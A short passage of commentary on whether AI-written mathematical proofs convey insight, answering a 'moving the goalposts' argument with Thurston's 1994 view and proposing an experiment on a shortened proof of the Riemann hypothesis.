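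He also says that critics who complain that AI proofs lack insight are moving the goalposts, because people tend to decide that a task never required real intelligence once a machine can do it. That may be true of some critics, but Thurston was arguing for understanding over theorems in 1994, long before AI could prove such theorems. The complaint is also about what people get from a proof, which doesn't depend on how intelligent its author was.

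Researchers could use Michie's criterion to test whether shortening a proof helps. One group of number theorists would study the shortened Riemann proof and another the original, and both groups would then try to prove related results without AI.
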